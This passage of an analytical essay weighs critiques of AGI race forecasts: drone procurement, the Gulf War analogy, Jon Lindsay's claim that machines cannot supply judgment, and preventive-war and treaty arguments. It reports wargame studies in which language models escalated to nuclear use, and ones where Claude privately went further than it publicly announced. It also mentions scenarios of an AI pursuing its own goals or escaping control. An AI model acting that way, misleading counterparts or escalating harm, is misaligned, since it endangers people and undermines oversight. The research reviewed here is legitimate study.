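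A short window could be long enough to win a war, since Germany defeated France in about six weeks and the coalition needed about as long against Iraq. But the leader would need a large stock of weapons ready when the window opened. Using the first few at once would reveal them and prompt opponents to start developing countermeasures, while waiting to build more would use up its lead.

### Ordering drones and getting them

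The American effort to buy drones in 2026 gives some idea of current production and fielding times. Small drones are about the easiest case, since they are cheap and companies already know how to make them. Even so, Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output* (2026) reports that the official in charge of building up the domestic industry said it was in the earliest and hardest phase, with output a fraction of Ukraine's.

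The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program picks suppliers through competitions called Gauntlets. The first ended in March 2026, and eleven companies did well enough that the Pentagon wanted thousands of drones from them. In August, Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, reported that a lack of parts was delaying deliveries. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reported that the Pentagon announced the winners of the second competition in September and plans to buy about 60,000 drones from them. The plan is ambitious, but the delays in the first round are a reason not to count these drones until they are delivered.

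Larger aircraft take much longer. DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026) describes uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside fighters. Prototypes are already flying, so most of the remaining time will go to production and fielding. Even if AI tripled the pace, the Air Force would need about two years.

Pentagon deliveries support Weisiger's point about countermeasures. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that American forces in the Middle East received more than 24,000 systems for stopping enemy drones in 2026, and about 1,300 one-way attack drones. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) notes that the United States announced the deployment of its first squadron of such attack drones only in December 2025. These figures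 count items, not money or combat value, but they show that the United States is buying large numbers of defenses against drones before it has many attack drones of its own.

Armed forces also need people and organizations to use what they buy. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts together. According to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the services were to receive directions by December 4 on creating careers in robotics, the Pentagon wants to send the President its choice of commander by January 7, and the command should reach "initial operational capability", when it can begin work, by October 1, 2027. A new command of this type needs authorization from Congress, though according to the memo Hegseth can delegate existing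 powers if Congress doesn't act in time.

A year is quick for a new military headquarters, but in the race ending of AI 2027, superintelligence arrives only two months later, when the Pentagon would have just started to run its drones through one command. The Army is also setting up its own command for autonomous systems. Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, dates the order to October 1, the day after Hegseth's speech. The two new commands could help each other or compete for the same work. Henry and Shattuck expect rivalry between the services and slow procurement to make AI adoption uneven, as happened with tanks and air power.

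None of this proves that a superintelligence would face the same delays. Ukraine's output shows that a country at war can build far more than the United States does in peacetime, so part of the American delay comes from a lack of urgency. Rules that require American-made parts also add to the delay. Reuters reports that the government is tightening them, but a frightened government could suspend them. In AI 2027, both countries waive regulations in their special economic zones, and AI instructs human workers in every detail of building factories.

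If this worked, a self-sufficient robot economy would double in about a year by AI 2027's estimate, or somewhat faster if it traded with the ordinary economy. If two countries began with equal industries, one that started six months earlier would have about 1.4 times the other's capacity, and one that started three months earlier would have about 1.2 times. A rival that began with twice as much industry would stay ahead of a country with a head start of less than a year.

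These modest ratios depend on the doubling time. AI 2027 speculates that the number of robots might eventually double in a few weeks, as some plants and insects do. If capacity doubled every month, a six-month lead would mean 64 times as much capacity, and the leader would have little trouble replacing lost drones. Drone orders in 2026 can't settle whether doubling will get that fast before the rival catches up.

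### The Gulf War as a comparison

Aschenbrenner is right that the Gulf War was extraordinarily one-sided. Malkasian (2021) gives 240 coalition dead, fewer than Aschenbrenner's 292, and puts the death rate at about one soldier in 3,700. In most previous wars it had been between two and five in every hundred. Weisiger doesn't dispute that a modern force can defeat an unprepared one with so few losses.

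However, much of the fighting took place before the 100-hour ground campaign. By Malkasian's account, air attacks had already destroyed 20 percent of Iraq's troops, tanks and armored personnel carriers and weakened morale. Technology was also not the only cause of the coalition's victory. Lambeth (1992), in *Desert Storm and Its Meaning*, lists joint planning, training, tactics and coalition management alongside technology among the subjects on which the war offered insight. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a 20-to-30-year lead in equipment, but the coalition also had forces that knew how to use that equipment and almost six months to move them to the region.

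The equipment itself had taken decades to develop. American Heritage traces guided weapons back to the Fritz X, a German radio-controlled bomb that hit the Allied landing fleet at Salerno in 1943. Most of the American weapons used in 1991 had been publicly known and fiercely controversial long before the war, except for the stealth aircraft, which were secret until 1988. This history supports both sides of the argument. A lead in knowledge can take decades to become a lead on the battlefield, but an enemy can also know about a weapon for years and still have no answer to it, which undercuts the expectation that countermeasures will appear automatically.

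Unlike Iraq, China has the industry to build countermeasures, and in a war over Taiwan it would be fighting close to home. The Gulf War is therefore good evidence of what a large lead in fielded weapons can do to a weaker army, but a poor guide to how much a year or two of better AI would help against China. It would be a better guide if the country leading in AI turned that lead into trained, well-supplied forces before China could do the same.

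The coalition achieved its aim of freeing Kuwait, but its crushing battlefield victory also left Saddam Hussein in control of Iraq. He put down uprisings by Shia and Kurds soon afterward, and his forces killed an estimated 20,000 Shia. According to Jamieson's Air Force history, General Norman Schwarzkopf thought that grounding Iraq's helicopters would have made little difference, because Saddam still had the tanks and artillery of 24 divisions that had not fought in the war.

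Weisiger makes the same point about the later wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the United States had ample military power and still couldn't impose the government it wanted. He doubts that AI propaganda would solve this. He argues that no message, however perfect, can make people act against their core interests, and that people who suspect an enemy's AI is behind a message may resist more strongly.

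Aschenbrenner's warning about dictators contains a possible answer. He imagines millions of robot police, AI that checks every citizen for dissent, and lie detectors that almost never fail. Occupiers with such tools wouldn't need to persuade anyone or risk many soldiers' lives, so the failures in Iraq and Afghanistan may be a poor guide to what a ruthless government could do. The occupiers would still need to build the robots and get them into the conquered country, which takes much longer than winning a battle.

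These political limits are serious for a government that wants to rule its rival, and less so for one that wants a single island. They matter least to a government that only wants to destroy its rival's data centers, because it doesn't have to govern anybody.

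## Jon Lindsay's case that machines cannot supply military judgment

Jon Lindsay, a former Navy intelligence officer who teaches at Georgia Tech, doubts that a machine could command at all, whereas Weisiger treats AGI as a very good military commander. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay 2025), which Perry World House published on the same day as Weisiger's essay, attacks both forecasts by name. Lindsay quotes Aschenbrenner's claim of a "decisive and overwhelming military advantage" and the passage in *AI 2027* where defense officials worry about a six-month lead. He fairly treats that passage as a summary of fears common among defense intellectuals.

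The title compares AGI forecasts to religious prophecies of the end of the world and to excrement. Lindsay uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech meant to persuade by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. He argues that stories about AGI are self-contradictory, that the people who tell them profit from alarm, and that the curves in *AI 2027* look more exact than they are. His fourth argument, the only one about war, is that machines can't supply the goals and values that guide command.

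### Contradictions, motives and curves

Lindsay thinks the principle of explosion, the logical rule that anything follows from a contradiction, explains how writers on AGI can predict both order and chaos. For example, suppose it is both raining and not raining. Because it is raining, the statement "it is raining or China will win" is true. Because it is not raining, the second half of that statement must be true, so China will win.

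Lindsay, however, takes his examples from Henry Kissinger's last book, written with Eric Schmidt, Craig Mundie and Eleanor Runde, and not from either forecast. Kissinger and his coauthors expect AI both to determine world order and to destabilize it, which is not a contradiction, since nuclear weapons have both shaped world order and endangered it. They also expect leaders to distrust their best intelligence and machines to kill with little uncertainty. These expectations are compatible too. In 1999 American bombers hit the building they were aiming at in Belgrade, but it turned out to be the Chinese embassy. The opposite endings of *AI 2027* don't contradict each other either, because they follow from different results of one committee vote. Fearon's comparison with Calvinball is a better version of this complaint.

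Lindsay is more convincing about the motives for exaggeration. He cites forecasts that investment in American data centers will reach $3 trillion by 2029, and perhaps more than $5 trillion by 2030. AI companies that ask for safety rules may also be putting smaller competitors at a disadvantage, and defense contractors can use the prospect of a Chinese victory to sell weapons. Lindsay calls this incentive to exaggerate "securitization", a looser use of a term that usually means presenting an issue as a threat to survival to justify exceptional measures.

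Such incentives, including Aschenbrenner's investment fund, are a good reason to check a claim, but they don't show it is false. Lindsay also makes the charge too broad to be much use. He says that dreams of paradise and nightmares of apocalypse both help to sell AI, so the motive can't help a reader tell good forecasts from bad ones. Frankfurt's definition doesn't fit these authors well either, because they attached dates to their predictions, which would be odd if they didn't care whether the predictions were true.

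Lindsay says the extrapolations in *AI 2027* create an "illusion of precision" and rest on dubious assumptions, though he doesn't say which. If, for example, some measure of AI ability must double eight times before AI can do a researcher's job, that takes 32 months when each doubling takes four months and 56 months when each takes seven. A modest disagreement about the trend therefore moves the date by two years. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede much of this in their caveat about the pace of progress in 2027.

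But if the data can't fix the date of AGI's arrival, they can't rule out an early one. Lindsay nevertheless puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero", and jokes that only quantum mechanics keeps it from being exactly zero. Such a confident forecast is hard to reconcile with his objection to false precision.

Some of Lindsay's confidence comes from his definition, a single system that exceeds human abilities in all areas, which is much stricter than the usual one. He accepts that machines will outperform people at many specific tasks, and AI research could be one of them. AI has already sped up that research enough to make "approximately zero" very hard to defend as the probability of the event Aschenbrenner has in mind. But Lindsay's main reason is that he thinks the forecasters misunderstand what human intelligence is, which has little to do with trends.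 He develops the part about judgment most.

### Where judgment enters a decision

Military writers often describe a decision as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, called the OODA loop. For example, a radar detects an aircraft, the radar operators work out that the aircraft is probably a bomber, a commander decides to shoot it down, and a crew fires a missile. The radar then shows the result, and the cycle starts again.

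Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, matched these steps to four parts of any decision: data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means using the available data to fill in missing information, and judgment means deciding what each possible outcome is worth. They placed judgment at the "decide" step, but in the 2025 essay Lindsay argues that it guides the whole cycle. That seems right, because an army's goals also determine what it observes.

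In their account, machines first took over much of the acting, with engines and long-range weapons, and then much of the observing, with sensors and digital networks. AI is now taking over some of the orienting, but Lindsay thinks judgment remains as human as it was in the Bronze Age.

For example, suppose that an AI gives a 90 percent chance that a truck is a missile launcher and a 10 percent chance that it is full of civilians. Let *p* be the chance that it is a launcher, *V* the value of destroying a launcher, and *C* the harm of killing the civilians. A commander who weighs the two should strike only if

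$$pV > (1-p)C$$

With these odds, that means striking only if killing the civilians is less than nine times as bad as destroying the launcher is good. Better sensors can improve the 90 percent, but no satellite picture contains the right value for *C*. (The laws of war also forbid some strikes however the sum comes out.)

Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that AI makes people more important in war, because armies need more judgment as prediction gets easier. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), they add that AI needs good data and clear judgment, which war may not provide. Their 2020 essay sorts military tasks as follows.

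| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as with targeting errors |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to attack the judgment that AI depends on. If AI is good at finding targets, an enemy can spread disinformation or present targets that are morally harder to strike. It can do this quickly and without advanced AI, so countermeasures could come sooner. They therefore think that wars with AI may be longer and less decisive. But this defense works best against a government that worries about its legitimacy, and it would do little against a disarming strike that is over in hours.

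### A limit on machines or a rule for commanders

Goldfarb and Lindsay concede that machines can apply any judgment that people can specify in advance. Once a commander has set *C* at nine times *V*, software can apply that judgment to a thousand trucks. But they doubt that anyone can specify judgment in advance for complicated cases. They point out that some diagnoses lead to one obvious treatment, while the treatment of diabetes or depression varies a lot from patient to patient. This objection was stronger in 2020 than it is now, because current models can follow even vague instructions in ordinary language.

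In the 2025 essay, Lindsay makes a deeper argument, that computers have nothing at stake, while people in war are prepared to kill and die. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that "computers don't give a damn." This may well be true, but a chess program can beat every human player without caring whether it wins.

This objection is particularly weak against Aschenbrenner's argument. In his account, people could choose the aims while billions of automated scientists design the weapons, so the machines wouldn't need values of their own. The objection seems more relevant to *AI 2027*, in which Agent-4 works toward its own ends. But an AI that consistently behaved as if it had goals would be just as dangerous as one that really cared about them.

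Lindsay's argument is much better as advice about what to delegate. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. That promise makes sense only if a government could give AI that decision. It may also be hard to keep in a crisis, because a commander who thinks the enemy's machines decide in seconds will be tempted to let his own do the same.

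### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested how models behave in command. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had better technology and 1,944 warheads, and the other had 347 warheads but a much larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

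On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time and had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Actions at the nuclear level carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that made them more extreme, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

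In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, which destroys cities. The games reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because of accidents and once because Gemini chose it. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession.

The models also showed strategic skill. Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but went further than announced in 60 to 70 percent of its more serious moves. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it won none of them against other models. It won 75 percent of games with a deadline, partly because its opponents had learned to expect restraint. Lindsay's dismissal of language models as machines for producing plausible text largely leaves open how well that text works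 as strategy.

It is less clear whether the models' choices reflected values of their own. Claude never resorted to all-out war, and GPT-5.2 tried to confine its nuclear strikes to military targets. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training on human ratings. But the models also had strong instructions. In one scenario, Payne warned them in the prompt that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation" and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, the side that held more territory at the deadline took everything.

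The scoring also favored escalation, because the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves. Most strategic threats had their full effect only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. The score counted territory, not civilian deaths. A concession usually meant losing territory under these rules, so it isn't very surprising that nobody made one.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small test of this problem at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. AI players led two nuclear powers with a border dispute. When the players set their own agendas, they avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. This partly supports Lindsay, since the players seem to have escalated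 because of a goal that people supplied. But in the earlier games nobody supplied a goal, and the models still pursued one. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so the contrast with Payne's results could have more than one cause.

### How stable a model's judgment is

Models recommended nuclear use far less often in a much larger test. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. On the crisis questions, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, though they recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of answers.

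The contrast with Payne's 95 percent is smaller than it looks, because he counted whole games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions across both players. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include it at least once. Reaching 95 percent would require a chance of about 9 percent per decision. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's goals and scoring, from opponents who hit back, and from differences between the models.

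Inconsistency is the more worrying result for a commander. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and on the crisis questions the models gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison, so people might not be much more consistent. But it is difficult to use an adviser who may recommend a nuclear threat and then, minutes later, recommend talks in the same crisis.

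The language a model reasons in can affect whether it launches a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models play a country that could destroy a defenseless rival without risk of retaliation. The instructions said nothing about civilians or morality. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and no Japanese runs. In another experiment, with instructions in English, it launched 93 percent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. In Japanese it often mentioned moral costs or the millions who would die. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

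Some models' answers include moral considerations that nobody put in the instructions, so it is hard to say that models can only apply values they are given on the spot. Those considerations presumably come from text that people wrote and from later training. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that published nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. In an earlier wargame summarized by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the most escalatory of five models was the only one without training on human feedback. Lindsay could fairly call all this borrowed human judgment, but people can supply judgment years before a battle, and the commander who relies on it may not know what they supplied.

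None of these experiments can show how a real crisis would go. The models had nothing at stake, and as Panda and Reddie stress, games between models are evidence about models, not human leaders. There has also been no nuclear war between great powers to check the results against. The results depend heavily on the setting. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay used more realistic scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, and found that nuclear use usually stayed limited and that stalemates were common. Newer models have also replaced the ones Payne tested. The experiments do show that models can reason about strategy, and that their judgment is too unstable to trust with a launch decision. This supports Lindsay's advice on delegation much more than his claim about what machines can't do.

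### A thousand targets in a day

Lindsay returned to the subject in March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, in an article republished by Georgia Tech (2026). He discusses a report that AI had helped American forces strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Planners used Anthropic's Claude together with Maven, a system that picks out possible targets from satellite images and other intelligence. Lindsay considers this decision support because people still chose what to attack. "Commanders still command," he writes, and he attributes the speed of the strikes to decades of practice.

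A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. That isn't how long anyone spent on each target, because many people were working at once and may have prepared much of the list beforehand. Still, a person can approve every strike while exercising very little judgment. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) warns that AI support can steer commanders toward the machine's choices.

Lindsay recognizes this risk but thinks an organization's own rules usually matter more. He suspects, for instance, that lax Israeli rules of engagement explain more of the civilian deaths in Gaza than trust in software does. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports Iran's figure of at least 168 dead. Lindsay says an American intelligence failure could have caused the strike, which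 leaves open whether AI had any part.

Lindsay worries most about ordinary dangers of this kind. In the 2025 essay, he warns that leaders who overrate their AI could miscalculate and stumble into long wars that it can't win. He also fears that armed forces will become bafflingly complex and spend on AI at the expense of people, and that officers who rely on AI will lose the habit of reading and thinking for themselves. He thinks disappointment with AI could also cause a global financial crisis, which might harm security more than any intelligence explosion.

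All of this could happen whether or not superintelligence is possible, and some of it would make a fast takeoff harder to use. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that even junior soldiers will need the education to question an AI's predictions and the technical skill to repair its systems. Armed forces that stopped training such people because they expected AI to replace them would need years to train more, and neither forecast's timetable allows for that delay.

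## Critics who say the race story makes war more likely

Other critics have a more specific worry than Lindsay's about leaders who overrate AI. If Chinese leaders believe that superintelligence will give the United States a decisive military advantage, they have a reason to attack American data centers first, and American leaders have the same reason to attack Chinese ones. This would be preventive war, which a country starts because it expects to be in a worse position later. (A preemptive attack comes when the enemy itself seems about to strike.)

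Two forum essays and two academic papers discuss the danger that the race story makes war more likely, and they name Aschenbrenner. Karl Mueller and Sarah Kreps, who wrote chapters in the same RAND volume as Fearon, address only the general claim. Kreps thinks a fast race could be safer than a slow one.

### A threat to one country or to everyone

In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Deogin (2024) accuses Aschenbrenner of helping to create the race he describes. The essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on July 15, 2024, six weeks after *Situational Awareness*, and does not give Deogin's full name or professional background.

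Deogin uses "securitization" in its usual sense, not Lindsay's looser one, and stresses that it works only if an audience accepts that there is a threat. The number of deaths doesn't determine which issues are treated as security threats. If pollution from a coal plant killed ten people a year in a neighboring country, nobody would expect the neighbor to bomb the plant. But if the first country fired a missile that killed five people, bombing the launch site would seem a normal response.

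Deogin takes the historical evidence from a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, who studied ten dangers to humanity, including nuclear weapons, climate change and the hole in the ozone layer. Governments could see each danger as a threat to everyone, which favors mutual restraint, or as a threat to their own country, which favors getting ahead. Sears found that efforts to deal with a danger tended to fail when governments mainly took the national view. After 1945, for instance, the great powers feared losing a nuclear arms race more than they feared the weapons, and plans for international control of atomic energy collapsed.

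Deogin finds the national view throughout *Situational Awareness*, which mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. It uses "existential" seven times, three of them about the race with China and only one clearly about a danger to humanity. Word counts are a crude measure, and Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly for the sake of safety, but the counts fit the overall direction of his argument.

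Sears's cases are suggestive, but military value may explain both why governments treat a technology as a national matter and why they won't give it up. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer had little military value, so governments gave up little by restricting them. If Aschenbrenner is right about superintelligence, it looks more like the atomic bomb. But Deogin counts biological weapons and nuclear nonproliferation as at least partial successes for restraint, even though biological and nuclear weapons had plenty of military value.

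Presenting AI as a threat to everyone can also lead to conflict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, wants a worldwide halt to advanced AI development and has said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. A Chinese general would have trouble telling whether such a strike was meant to enforce the halt or to keep America ahead.

Deogin also thinks that alarm could make AGI arrive sooner. If AGI costs as much as Aschenbrenner expects, perhaps only a government that feared for its survival would pay for it, so a calmer government would have more time before AGI arrives. This argument looks weaker now, because companies have kept building without a national project.

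There is more support for the idea that talk of a race could start one. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but think it may feel compelled to if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress recommended a program for AGI modeled on the Manhattan Project. President Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But his administration also allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which seems inconsistent with being in a race for survival.

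### Limited wars and a dominant America

Conrad Kunadu, a doctoral candidate in international relations at Oxford, made a related case in a forum essay in early 2025. His profile at the Grand Union doctoral training partnership describes his main interest as biotechnology and bioweapons. He argues against what Aschenbrenner calls "AGI realism", the view that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead and must not mishandle the task.

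Kunadu argues that most wars are limited, meaning that a government commits only part of its strength to a particular political aim, so willpower and cost often matter more than technology. Like Weisiger, he cites Afghanistan, where the United States failed despite spending about $2.3 trillion and having an economy nearly 1,200 times as large.

This is a good reason not to plan for every war as if superintelligence would decide it, but it does little to address Aschenbrenner's main fear, that a rival could disarm or conquer the United States. Kunadu accepts that technology would be critical in a total war, but objects that preparing for one would signal hostile intentions and so make it more likely.

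Kunadu also doubts that an American lead would let Washington set the rules for everyone else's AI. In the 1990s, the United States had no serious rival, but it couldn't persuade India and Pakistan to join the nuclear nonproliferation treaty or stop them from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. He fears that a government determined to control AI worldwide would end up relying on military threats.

Kunadu's use of power transition theory is less convincing. In that theory, war is most likely when a rising country challenges the leading one. Kunadu infers that a large American advantage might provoke a correspondingly large effort to overturn it. But the theory also implies that the danger comes when China catches up, which would be a reason for America to stay well ahead.

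### The reason to attack early

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give the most careful version of the argument about preventive war. Corin Katzke works at Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with AI risk, and Gideon Futerman is at Oxford. They accept Aschenbrenner's premises for the sake of argument and try to show that these lead away from his conclusion:

1. The first country with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons.
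2. Governments know this, act rationally and care most about survival.
3. A government whose rival is close to superintelligence therefore faces a threat to its survival.
4. It must act before the rival succeeds, because afterward it won't be able to resist.
5. A limited attack, by hacking, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, may seem less dangerous than waiting.
6. So a race to superintelligence creates a serious risk of war between great powers.

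Katzke and Futerman argue that only three things could remove this risk. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The leader might keep its project secret, but the data centers, power supplies and staff would be very hard to hide. The rival might think it could still win, but then the race would have to be close, which would leave no time to slow down for safety.

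The third possibility is the most awkward for Aschenbrenner, because the two-year lead he wants would give America time for safety work but also give China more reason to attack, since it would have little hope of catching up. China would have less reason to attack if the lead were two months, but America would then have almost no time for safety work. Aschenbrenner knows about the danger of an attack but thinks losing the race would be worse.

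China might have less need to attack if it can steal the leading model, as in *AI 2027*, where the theft of Agent-2 keeps DeepCent in the race. Katzke and Futerman point out that better security would prevent such theft. Protecting model weights may still be wise, but it could make war more likely.

Timing is a weak point in this argument. Katzke and Futerman say that superintelligence would have to arrive suddenly to be decisive, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. But a sudden arrival would also give rivals little warning. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China would have the few months of takeoff to recognize what was happening, choose its targets and accept the risk of nuclear war. It could attack earlier, while the data centers were under construction, but it would then be risking nuclear war on the basis of a forecast.

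Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which countries that fall behind regularly turn to military force. This is weak evidence, because people who play a game about transformative AI already accept that it is coming, while real leaders might not.

### How much trust restraint requires

Katzke and Futerman want the two countries to agree that neither will build superintelligence. They think the race is what game theorists call a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer that nobody built superintelligence and would race only out of fear that the other will. Both have reason to prefer this, because superintelligence might escape control or start a war, and whoever controlled it could overthrow democracy at home. They think the common comparison of an arms race to the prisoner's dilemma is wrong here, because in that game each player does better by cheating whatever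 the other does.

In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their table seems to print the last two the wrong way round, but these values fit the argument.) Let *R* be the payoff when both hold back, *T* the payoff from racing alone, *P* the payoff when both race, and *S* the payoff from holding back alone. As long as *R* is greater than *T* and *P* is at least *S*, holding back is better if the chance *q* that the other country will do the same satisfies

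$$q > \frac{P-S}{(R-T)+(P-S)}$$

With their numbers, the threshold is one in nine, which makes cooperation look easy. The answer changes a great deal if other numbers are used.

| Payoffs | Confidence in the other side needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 11% |
| Racing alone is worth 9 instead of 2 | 50% |
| Holding back alone is worth −50 instead of 0 | 86% |
| Holding back alone and a two-sided race are both worth −50 | Any chance at all |
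| Racing alone is worth 12 instead of 2 | No confidence is enough |

The original value of zero for holding back alone is hard to reconcile with their first premise. A country at the mercy of a rival with a decisive advantage has lost nearly everything, so the third row seems closer to what they describe. But if a race is likely to end in war or an AI takeover, the fourth row is closer, and restraint makes sense even with very little trust. Aschenbrenner thinks America could probably win a race and control the result, so the last row may fit his view.

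Katzke and Futerman also show how a rational government could choose to build something it fears. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build one. Inspections that cut the second chance to 5 percent would reverse the decision.

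They think such inspections are possible because superintelligence would need enormous data centers, which are easy to see from above. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide more evidence. They concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make a violation harder to spot.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, are much less hopeful about verifying limits on AI in general. They think arms control works best when inspectors can tell military from civilian technology without learning other secrets. AI meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman use earlier work by the same two scholars but argue that a superintelligence project would be distinguishable from ordinary AI. That is doubtful, because companies train their best commercial models in the largest data centers, and a satellite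 that can detect a data center can't show what is running inside it.

Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would be unstable if the race were close. Any country that signed could break the treaty, start its own intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage, and each would fear that the other was about to do so. A ban on superintelligence might not survive even a few months of cheating if a few months matter as much as he believes, whereas a treaty that leaves both sides with thousands of nuclear warheads can survive some cheating because a few hundred more change little.

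This objection gets stronger as the takeoff time gets shorter, because inspectors would have less time to catch a cheat. An early arrival date also makes it less likely that inspections will exist at all. Deogin notes that the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, took only about a year to draw up and negotiate. The negotiations failed, but Deogin thinks this was partly because America already had the bomb and the Soviet Union didn't, and hopes for a better result while neither side has superintelligence.

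### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner wants an American lead large enough to give the United States "room to maneuver", rather than a treaty between equals. The United States might, for example, spend an extra six months making superintelligence safe and then press other countries to accept safety rules.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that events would unfold as Aschenbrenner expects. They argue that he has to assume China won't attack while America pulls ahead, and that afterward it will either accept American rules or lose its government without too much harm. He also has to assume that Washington will want to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. Aschenbrenner worries that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, but they add that an American monopoly could give a dictator in Washington the same power.

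The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent because, as Deogin notes, it continued after the German bomb program had failed. During the "missile gap" scare, American officials thought they were behind the Soviet Union when they weren't. A government that feels threatened may not notice that it has a lead, let alone give part of it up. Even so, these examples don't show that a close race would be safer than a large lead. A country that is only two months ahead has almost no time for safety work, even if it wants to do it.

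### What leaders would have to believe

Mueller, of RAND, thinks an AI race could cause a war only if AI gave leaders a new motive to attack and deterrence failed. He defines AGI as AI that can do a wide range of important tasks better than people and can improve itself. He doesn't expect it before the 2030s, and thinks armed forces and economies would then need more than a few years to absorb it.

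Mueller argues, though, that the risk of war depends less on these dates than on what leaders believe about them. Even if Kannegieter's objections to AGI by 2027 are right, China might still attack if its leaders believed that America was about to build it. Mueller compares their possible state of mind to that of Japan's government in 1941, when desperation led it into a disastrous war.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Leaders have never dealt with superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program, and it is hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear-armed rival over data centers that look harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be much more likely if an intelligence explosion were clearly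 under way. They also think a race could help turn a crisis over Taiwan into a war.

China may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that it might instead let the Americans get to AGI first, steal what it can, and rely on being better at putting the technology to use. He adds that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company. Waiting is reasonable if an American lead brings a gradual advantage, but it would be reckless if the lead is decisive, as Aschenbrenner argues.

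A short timeline gives leaders less time to become convinced that superintelligence is real, which makes an attack less likely. But if they are convinced anyway, they also have less time to check the evidence or reach an agreement, which makes an attack harder to prevent.

### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller sorts the possible defenses into three approaches, which a government can combine.

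| Approach | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
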